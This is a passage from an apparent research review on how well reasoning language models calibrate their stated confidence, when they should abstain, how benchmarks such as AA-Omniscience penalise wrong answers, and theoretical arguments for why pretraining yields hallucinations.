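Calibration improved even where accuracy fell, so the improvement was not just a by-product of getting more answers right. Qwen3 gives the cleanest comparison because it uses the same weights with thinking on and off. However, its figure of 0.063 may be a mistake, because its published results with thinking on are identical in every column to those for QwQ, another of the six reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues also ran two variants of the TriviaQA test in which Qwen3 has its own figures. With thinking on, ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.079 when the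 model stated its confidence only in words, and from 0.238 to 0.169 when it gave a number directly. The results therefore still show that thinking improved Qwen3's calibration, although the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The ordinary Qwen2.5 model gave a confidence of 85% or 95% on more than four fifths of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill gave a wider range of confidence levels but still rarely went below 55%, which makes it overconfident on any test where it usually fails.

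### What in the reasoning helps

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of reasoning after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, then asked the model for an answer and a confidence level. They used the factual questions because accuracy on them changes little with more reasoning. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as the chain went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

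In one example, the question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill correctly answered "Cleisthenes" wherever the researchers stopped its reasoning. Its confidence rose when it stated a supporting detail, fell when it mentioned Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out.

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's chains and gave the edited versions back to the model. One edit removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. In a separate test they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. The results on TriviaQA were as follows:

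| Reasoning given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases of uncertainty | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

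Removing the alternatives and backtracking damaged calibration most, while removing the explicit assessment of confidence had little effect. Without alternatives and backtracking, the chain made a one-sided case for the answer, so it is unsurprising that the model became overconfident. The same edit also made the chain much shorter, so the experiment does not separate the effect of alternatives from that of length. The experiment does show that stated confidence depends heavily on the text in the model's context.

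Ordinary models also improved when their prompts included three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. EXAONE-3.5's ECE improved least, from 0.118 to 0.096. A model can therefore get much of the benefit without being trained to reason at length.

Podolak and Verma propose that a model has no reliable sense of its confidence to report, and has to write out the competing answers before it can judge between them. They controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about each of 270 questions. If its reasoning ended early, their software added "Wait," to make it continue. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy barely changed (51% and 53%). Semantic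 entropy, computed from ten immediate answers that took a similar number of tokens in total, had an AUROC of 0.89.

They also gave the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and had it estimate how likely each candidate was to be DeepSeek's final answer. With the longest chains, the entropy of these estimates detected errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The two scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.57, so they sometimes differed on which answers were likely to be wrong. GPT-4o-mini may also have used its own knowledge of the subject.

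This shows that the text of the reasoning contains most of the information needed for a score as good as DeepSeek's own. The model may still have had such information before it reasoned. The studies of internal signals found that probes can predict a model's errors from its activations before it answers. A model that states its confidence poorly without reasoning may therefore have the information but be unable to express it.

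### Worse results on obscure facts

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) obtained less favourable results with some of the same models. They compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models trained to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, and with reasoning models that had also gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

On AIME competition mathematics, both kinds of training improved calibration. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of 0.752. R1-Distill, which learned by imitation, had an accuracy of 66% and an ECE of 0.240. Skywork-OR1, which developers trained further from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning, had a lower ECE of 0.183, but its accuracy was also lower, at 51%.

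On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, R1-Distill was worse calibrated than the ordinary model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.702 against 0.623. Skywork-OR1 had an ECE of 0.624, almost the same as the ordinary model's. The models also stopped declining to answer. The table shows how many times each model declined on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual test.

| Family | Ordinary model | Trained by imitation | Further trained by reinforcement learning |
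|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

The extra answers were rarely right. On questions that the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model had declined, the two reasoning models of that size scored 3.7% and 3.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.4% on the questions that DeepSeek-V3 had declined. But R1 was better calibrated than V3 on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515, so reasoning models are not always more overconfident about facts. Zeng and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and declined more of them.

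### More effort and a second look

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. They were well calibrated on tests where their accuracy was nearly perfect, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA and GPQA. A model that is almost always confident will show this pattern, because its calibration error shrinks as its accuracy approaches its confidence.

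Mei and colleagues then raised the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini from low to high. On GPQA, average accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. On average, both models became more confident in their wrong answers. Extra effort therefore improved calibration where it produced more right answers, but made it worse where the models lacked the facts.

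Models also reviewed their own reasoning. In a new session, a model received the question, its first answer and the reasoning behind it, and had to give a new confidence level without changing the answer. In one example, a model had guessed with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, when the correct year was 1969. On review, the model noted that the date rested on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

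Neutrally asking the model to reconsider slightly increased the average calibration error, while telling it to find flaws reduced the error, most of all on SimpleQA. Reviewing improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

The gain may have come from the critical prompt lowering every stated confidence, rather than from the models finding their mistakes. Lowering every confidence reduces the ECE of an overconfident model without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An improvement in AUROC would have been better evidence of that ability, but Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error.

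### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Mei and colleagues did not test matching ordinary models, so their finding that reasoning models are overconfident is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that ordinary ones are worse. Mei and colleagues also compared low with high reasoning effort, rather than no reasoning with some. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished reasoning chains, calibration did not reliably improve, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the reasoning a model does by default.

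The conflict with Zeng and colleagues is more direct, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill. Their results can be put side by side:

| Test | Study | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | ECE, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 35% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 |
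| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 5% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 |
| AIME | Zeng and colleagues | 10% → 66% | 0.752 → 0.240 |

Question difficulty accounts for much of the variation. R1-Distill seldom stated confidence below 55% on TriviaQA. If it also seldom went below 55% on SimpleQA, where it was right 7% of the time, its ECE there could not be much below 0.48. On AIME its calibration improved largely because its accuracy rose to match its confidence.

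The prompt also matters. Yoon and colleagues asked models to assess their confidence explicitly and then choose one of ten described levels, whereas Zeng and colleagues asked for a "best guess" and a percentage. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead, R1-Distill's advantage in ECE nearly disappeared on TriviaQA (0.184 against 0.195) and reversed slightly on NonambigQA (0.380 against 0.374). GLM-Z1 did clearly worse than GLM-4 on NonambigQA (0.306 against 0.217). The reasoning models kept their lead in AUROC, so reasoning still helped models rank their answers on these questions, but it did not reliably make the numbers accurate.

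On SimpleQA, it did not improve ranking either. The three 32-billion-parameter models had AUROCs between 0.611 and 0.615. Podolak and Verma found a large gain on factual questions, but they mixed SimpleQA with easier questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. A model can score well on such a mixture by being less confident on obscure questions, but on SimpleQA alone it has to distinguish the obscure questions it can answer from those it can't.

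Zeng and colleagues also left declined questions out of their calibration scores, which could have made the ordinary models look better calibrated than they were. This does not explain the gap between the two kinds of model, which was similar on the questions both attempted. The fall in "I don't know" responses is harder to interpret. The models were asked for their best guess, so some of the fall may reflect following that instruction more closely instead of poorer self-knowledge.

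How the model learned to reason is another likely factor. R1-Distill imitated a stronger model that knows more facts, so it may have learned to sound confident about questions it could not answer. The partial recovery after reinforcement learning and the good results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this explanation. But R1 is far larger than the other reasoning models, so the comparison does not separate the effects of training and size.

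### Length and the shape of uncertainty

The reasoning also gives clues to whether the answer is right. The simplest is its length, since models tend to write more when they have difficulty. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that length predicts errors about as well as stated confidence, and that the two contain partly different information. The effect remained after they adjusted for the difficulty of the problem. They attribute much of it to "forking" tokens, where the entropy of the next token is high because the text could continue in several ways. After a finished calculation, for example, the model might conclude, check the result or try another method, whereas "23 × 47 =" has only one right continuation. A chain with many forking tokens can take many detours, which make it longer.

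Devic and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason is what makes length informative. Althoubi disputes this because, on open-ended mathematics, length was no more informative with Qwen3's thinking on than with it off, and the best result for length came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference between the studies to answer format, because their results agree on multiple-choice tests.

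The length of a reasoning chain is weak evidence of whether a single answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the test. But the ranges overlapped substantially, and some chains are long because the problem is long. A model needs more text to multiply eight numbers than four, even if it makes no mistakes.

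In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) studied how uncertainty changes along the reasoning chain. At each token they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose, and an estimate of how well the training data supported the prediction. They did this for both the next token and the final answer, which gave six curves. They summarised each curve by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right.

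On GSM8K word problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five small models. It was highest for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, but on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC for the same model was 0.519, close to chance. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and test, so the good scores do not show that one classifier would work on other models or tests. The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K. This could let a system abandon a bad attempt early, though a short solution to a school problem may be nearly finished by then.

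Uncertainty was generally higher throughout the incorrect chains of reasoning, and in most cases it fell less as they went on. (The paper's discussion section reverses the second finding, contradicting its detailed results.) In one example, the model was asked how much more likely one dice event was than another, with probabilities of 50% and 25%. It considered both the difference and the ratio, chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of the expected 25%. Its uncertainty rose sharply at the sentence where it chose the ratio. But the curve had several other peaks, so a reader who did not know the right answer could not have located the error from the curve alone.

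Confidence signals that rank answers fairly well may still not improve a system's decisions. Althoubi had models answer each problem eight times and weighted the votes by confidence signals. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weights changed the result in only 1.5% of cases, and those changes were right 56% of the time.

### Whether "wait" expresses doubt

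Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "maybe", which looks like doubt. Training shapes every word a model writes, so whether such a word reflects doubt or habit depends on what makes it more likely. "Wait" reflects some computed information about a mistake if it is more likely after a mistake than after a correct step, and is a habit of style if it is equally likely after both.

Words of uncertainty appear more often in wrong answers on some tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong answers while controlling for the length of the reasoning. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong answers had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters (p = 0.0007). The difference was not significant on a second set of problems. Self-corrections, the category closest to "wait", were not significantly more frequent in wrong answers on either set.

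The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues shows that these words affect stated confidence but are not its only source. Without "I think" and "maybe", R1-Distill became overconfident, but it still tended to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837. It mostly chose 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right. In a published example of this edit, "Wait, maybe it's from another country" stayed in the text, so the experiment does not test the word "wait" itself.

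A "wait" can also start a check when the model has no doubt to express. In one of Podolak and Verma's examples, the model had concluded that the Fitzwilliam Museum was definitely in Cambridge. The software added "Wait," and the model continued with "just to double-check", the kind of text that usually follows that word. Such a learned habit of checking can still produce information about an answer, since forced reasoning of this kind improved stated confidence on factual questions.

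The evidence so far suggests that a written "wait" is mainly a learned way to start a check, and that what the model writes next is more informative than the word itself. A more direct test would be to give a model two copies of the same reasoning, one with the correct "23 × 47 = 1,081" and the other with the incorrect "23 × 47 = 1,071", and compare the probability that the next word is "wait". If that probability were consistently higher after the wrong product across many such pairs, it would be evidence of computed doubt.

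## When to abstain and how abstention is scored

Even a perfect confidence signal isn't enough to decide when a model should abstain, because the decision also depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. If a model estimates a 60% chance that its answer is right, it should answer in a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, but "I don't know" would be a better answer to a nurse asking about a drug dose.

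### What counts as abstention

A model that declines to give a definite answer is not always abstaining, and a model that sounds unsure may still be answering. Here are four replies to a question about an obscure writer's birthday:

| Reply | Type |
|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Abstention |
| "I can't share personal details about private individuals." | Safety refusal |
| "Probably 14 October, but I'm not certain." | Hedged answer |
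| "Some time in autumn." | Partial answer |

A safety refusal follows from a policy, so a model may refuse even if it knows the answer. A hedged answer still commits to a claim that a grader can mark right or wrong. A partial answer leaves out the detail the model is unsure of, and is often more useful than a guess or "I don't know".

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its grading with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, the reply counts as "not attempted". A safety refusal would probably be graded the same way, so a test of abstention works best with questions that don't trigger one.

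### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if p is greater than λ(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The table shows the rule for four penalties, with the expected score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right and for a random guess at a birthday.

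| λ | Answer only if p is above | Expected score at p = 80% | Expected score at p = 1/365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 | −8.97 |

Even the birthday guess is worth making when there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 9 the model should decline a question it has an 80% chance of getting right. C. K. Chow set out the classic version of this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Chow's system rejects a pattern when the probability of misreading it is too high, given the relative penalties for errors and rejections.

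Some school exams use small penalties. If a wrong answer on a five-option question loses a quarter of a point, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Blind guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so it gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option still benefits from guessing.

Abstaining may also have a value, as the fallback does in the stopping rule of Davidov and colleagues. If that value is r, the threshold becomes (λ + r)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If abstaining only wastes the user's time, r is negative and the threshold falls.

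The rule needs both calibration and discrimination. At λ = 3, the overconfident model in the earlier ten-question example would answer every question and score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 per question. If its confidence were lowered to 60% on every question, it would decline them all and score 0. To score above 0, it would have to identify the questions it has more than a 75% chance of answering correctly.

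### Coverage and error rate

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer. Two numbers describe its performance. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Imagine a perfectly calibrated model with 100 questions. It has 95% confidence on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20 and 10% on the last 20. If it follows the threshold rule, the expected results are:

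| λ | Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 68 | 32 | 32% | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 66 | 14 | 17.5% | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 54 | 6 | 10% | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 20 |

At λ = 9, answering every question would score 68 − 9 × 32 = −220. Moving from the first row to the second removes 18 wrong answers and loses only two right ones, because the model is nearly always wrong on the questions it drops. Moving from the third to the fourth removes four wrong answers and loses 16 right ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for mistakes is very high. If the signal did not separate right answers from wrong ones, the model would drop questions at random, and the error rate would stay at 32% however many it dropped.

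In this example, a threshold of 75% gives an error rate of 10% rather than 25%, because the threshold applies to the least certain answer the model gives, and most of the others are more likely to be correct. Someone who wants to limit the error rate therefore needs another way to set the threshold.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold from questions with known answers and give a statistical guarantee about new ones. Suppose a hospital wants no more than 5% of questions to receive a wrong answer. One version of the method works like this:

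1. The hospital runs the model on 999 questions with known answers and records the model's confidence and whether each answer was right.
2. For each possible threshold, it counts how many wrong answers the model would have given.
3. It picks the lowest threshold for which (wrong answers + 1) / (999 + 1) is at most 5%. This allows 49 wrong answers.

The added 1 allows for the model getting the next question wrong. The probability of a wrong answer to the next question is guaranteed to be at most 5%, averaged over the random choice of the 999 questions.

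The method doesn't assume that the model's confidence is calibrated. If the confidence signal is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the model has to decline more questions. The method does assume exchangeability, which means that every order of the new question and the 999 old ones is equally likely. This assumption fails if the hospital starts to receive different kinds of question. If the hospital changes the model, the old confidence scores no longer apply, and it has to repeat the procedure.

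The 5% is also a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If the model answers only 40% of all questions, up to 12.5% of its answers could be wrong. The guarantee doesn't apply to each type of question separately, so a model that is always right about capitals and often wrong about birthdays can meet the target if few people ask about birthdays.

### Why pretraining produces errors

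If declining is so often the better choice, it is puzzling that models guess so much. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation, first in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. Their argument has these steps:

1. Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text, which leaves it roughly calibrated.
2. For an arbitrary fact that the text does not contain, nothing separates the true answer from plausible false ones.
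3. A calibrated model that cannot separate true statements from false ones will produce some false ones, even if the training text has no errors.
4. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead.
5. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
6. Under such grading, guessing is the best policy.
7. Developers optimise their models for these benchmarks, so the guessing survives.

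To prove the third step, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with classifying them. Their imagined test, called "Is It Valid", consists half of true statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half of false ones, drawn evenly from the set E of plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test if it labels a statement as valid whenever its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods. If V is the set of valid statements, then

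error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of classification error. Suppose the model wrongly labels k falsehoods as valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so together they add k/(2|E|) to the classification error. But the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them with probability above k/|E|, which is twice what they add to the classification error.

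Now suppose it wrongly rejects true statements that make up a share m of the training distribution. These add m/2 to the classification error. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about m to statements below the cut-off, as the training distribution does. Each true statement below the cut-off gets at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

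A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The training text contains many definite dates, so the model's miscalibration, δ, is large. Pretraining works against such a model because, when δ is far from zero, the model can lower its training loss just by scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

The inequality also covers errors with other causes. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, though the correct answer is 1. It reads tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning and counted correctly. Written reasoning is a better remedy here than abstention because V3 lacked a procedure for counting the letters.

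### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data divided by the total number of training examples, N. For example, a training set might contain ten sentences that give birthdays: five for Einstein, three for Curie and one each for two other people. Half of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, because the denominator counts sentences rather than people.

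With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on such data satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is calibrated, a million training examples give a lower bound of about 8%, and 100 million give about 18%. As N grows, the bound approaches 19.5%.

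The model's errors come mostly from people whose birthdays it has never seen, since it could memorise the singletons. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often new questions will be about these unseen people, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many names in a sample have appeared only once, many others probably haven't appeared yet. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so the bound is nearly the best possible for facts of this kind.

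The theorem assumes that facts are random and independent of each other, and that test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Real facts are often partly predictable, like the nationality of a basketball player, and the questions people ask a chatbot differ from the text it learned from. The 20% is therefore an illustration of how the bound works, not an estimate for any actual model.

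### Why grading encourages guessing

Right-or-wrong grading is the threshold rule with λ = 0. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a hallucination.

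In Zeng and colleagues' results, two reasoning models got less than 4% right on the obscure questions that an ordinary model had declined. With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), answering 100 such questions would gain each model three or four points, but with λ = 1 it would lose each about 93.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question's instructions, an approach also called an open rubric. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula is the threshold rule in reverse, giving the penalty for a chosen threshold. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 90% gives 9. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such thresholds, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software, because a separate hallucination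 test would have little effect if every other test still rewarded guessing.

Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer. Otherwise, one model may outscore another only because its tendency to abstain happens to suit the undisclosed penalty. A model with good confidence estimates can do well at every stated target, which Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration". Testers can check this without asking the model for a probability, by changing the target and seeing whether its answers and abstentions change as they should.

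### Objections to the argument

The theorem about pretraining makes hallucination inevitable only for calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use for most questions, so the practical issue is how many useful answers are lost when a model abstains to avoid errors.

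Kalai and colleagues argue that better models will still need to abstain, even though they will know more facts and can search for others. Their accuracy will not reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. When a search fails, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

The last step of the argument, that benchmarks cause models to guess, has the least support. Such grading provably rewards guessing, but Kalai and colleagues did not test its effect by training models under different grading schemes. Developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training however public benchmarks score them, as Arora and colleagues did when they ranked "I don't know" between right and wrong answers. Other parts of post-training could also encourage guessing, for instance if human raters prefer confident replies.

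A stated target might also teach models to be careful only when the prompt includes one. Most users never mention a penalty, so developers would still have to choose a default level of caution. Testing at many targets would show whether a model can adjust its caution, but not whether its default suits a particular user, such as a nurse or a quiz player.

Three possible scores are also too few for much of what models write. A biography with one wrong date and one with ten would both count as errors. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a model can give an answer that is correct for mobiles, and the mistake can't be detected from the text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and defend the three categories as an improvement on two. When the question has no answer, as in the cases collected in AbstentionBench, p is zero for every definite answer, so any penalty above zero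 favours abstaining.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis and colleagues (2024) give a more abstract argument for abstention, based on the theory of computation, in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They study systems that reason consistently, meaning they can handle a problem in any equivalent wording, such as "What is the time?" and "Tell me the time!" They prove that on some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, any consistent system that always answers will be wrong infinitely often. Paradoxically, a program that does not reason consistently can be right on the same problems.

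To avoid ever being wrong, a consistent system must sometimes say "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues show that such a system must implicitly compute an "I don't know" function, which determines when it gives up. Detecting wrong answers can be harder than solving the original problems, so the system can't answer everything and filter out the mistakes afterwards.

This theorem concerns idealised programs that face infinitely many problems and wordings, so it doesn't directly describe present models. "Infinitely often" could still mean once in a trillion questions. Present models also don't meet the theorem's conditions, since rewording a question can change their answers and nobody expects them to always be right. The theorem is about eliminating all errors, whereas the threshold rule accepts some errors in exchange for more answers.

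### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise guessing. The original version, by Jackson and colleagues, had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answered without search or other tools, and another model graded the answers.

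If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, its score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This is the average score at λ = 1, multiplied by 100. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator contains every question that the model did not get right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, and not how often its answers are wrong. Two imaginary models with 100 questions each show the difference:

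| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 70, 18, 12 | 30, 21, 49 |
| Hallucination rate | 18/30 = 60% | 21/70 = 30% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 18/88 = 20% | 21/51 = 41% |
| Omniscience Index | 52 | 9 |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate, but it gives fewer wrong answers and its answers are more reliable. The rate can rise when a model improves. If Model A correctly answered one of the 12 questions it declined, its rate would go up from 60% to 62%, because the same 18 errors would be divided by 29 instead of 30. The rate is useful for comparing how models behave when they lack an answer, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the error rate among answers.

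One limit of the index is that a model could rank highly by declining every question. It would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results Jackson and colleagues published. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at high effort was more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so its index was about −10. No model came close to declining everything, and the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

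AA-Omniscience is not quite an open rubric either, because its original prompt did not state a confidence threshold. It told models only to answer if they were confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong. At λ = 1 the best threshold is 50%, so a model that took "confident" to mean 90% would abstain too often and lose points. The calibrated model in the coverage example would score 36 with a 90% threshold, compared with 52 with a 50% threshold.

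### Current scores

In version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reduced the set to 3,000 questions. It removed those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and renamed the index the Net Score. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
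|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The most accurate model does not have the best Net Score. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

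Which model scores higher depends on λ, the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by 68 to 59. Gemini 4 Carbon moves ahead at a penalty of about 0.5, and at λ = 3 the same answers would score about 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 2 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if the prompt had announced the higher penalty, so its score at λ = 3 may understate what it could do.

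In results from September 2026 on the original version, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 at max effort was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points as a share of all questions, so abstentions fell. These changes cancel at λ = 1, so the index stayed level, but at λ = 3 the score would have clearly fallen.

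The other change was a real improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, with no loss of accuracy. This counts against the idea that a model can hallucinate less only by answering fewer questions correctly.

Scores like these now affect a prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. Suppose a model has 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions out of 100. The two parts contribute 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 points to the index. If the model then answers one of the 20 declined questions, a right answer adds 0.036 points and a wrong one takes away 0.125. Answering pays only if its chance of being right is above

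0.125 / (0.125 + 0.036) = 78%

So the ranking rewards more caution than the Net Score, for which the threshold is 50%, because a right answer raises accuracy but also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate. The threshold also depends on the model's other results, so the instructions could not state a single target. Other parts of the ranking still use right-or-wrong grading. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, asks models for a confidence score with each answer, but only correct answers earn points.

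## Reasoning about facts the model does not have

Reasoning cannot reveal a birthday that a model never learned, so the earlier decision rule treated reasoning about it as a waste of tokens. But reasoning can also do harm by changing whether the model answers. For example, a model that would have said "I don't know" at once might instead give a wrong date after long reasoning.

### More reasoning and more wrong answers

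Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, without search or other tools. FACTS Parametric reflects what people commonly ask, and FRAMES questions often combine several facts. One FRAMES question is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

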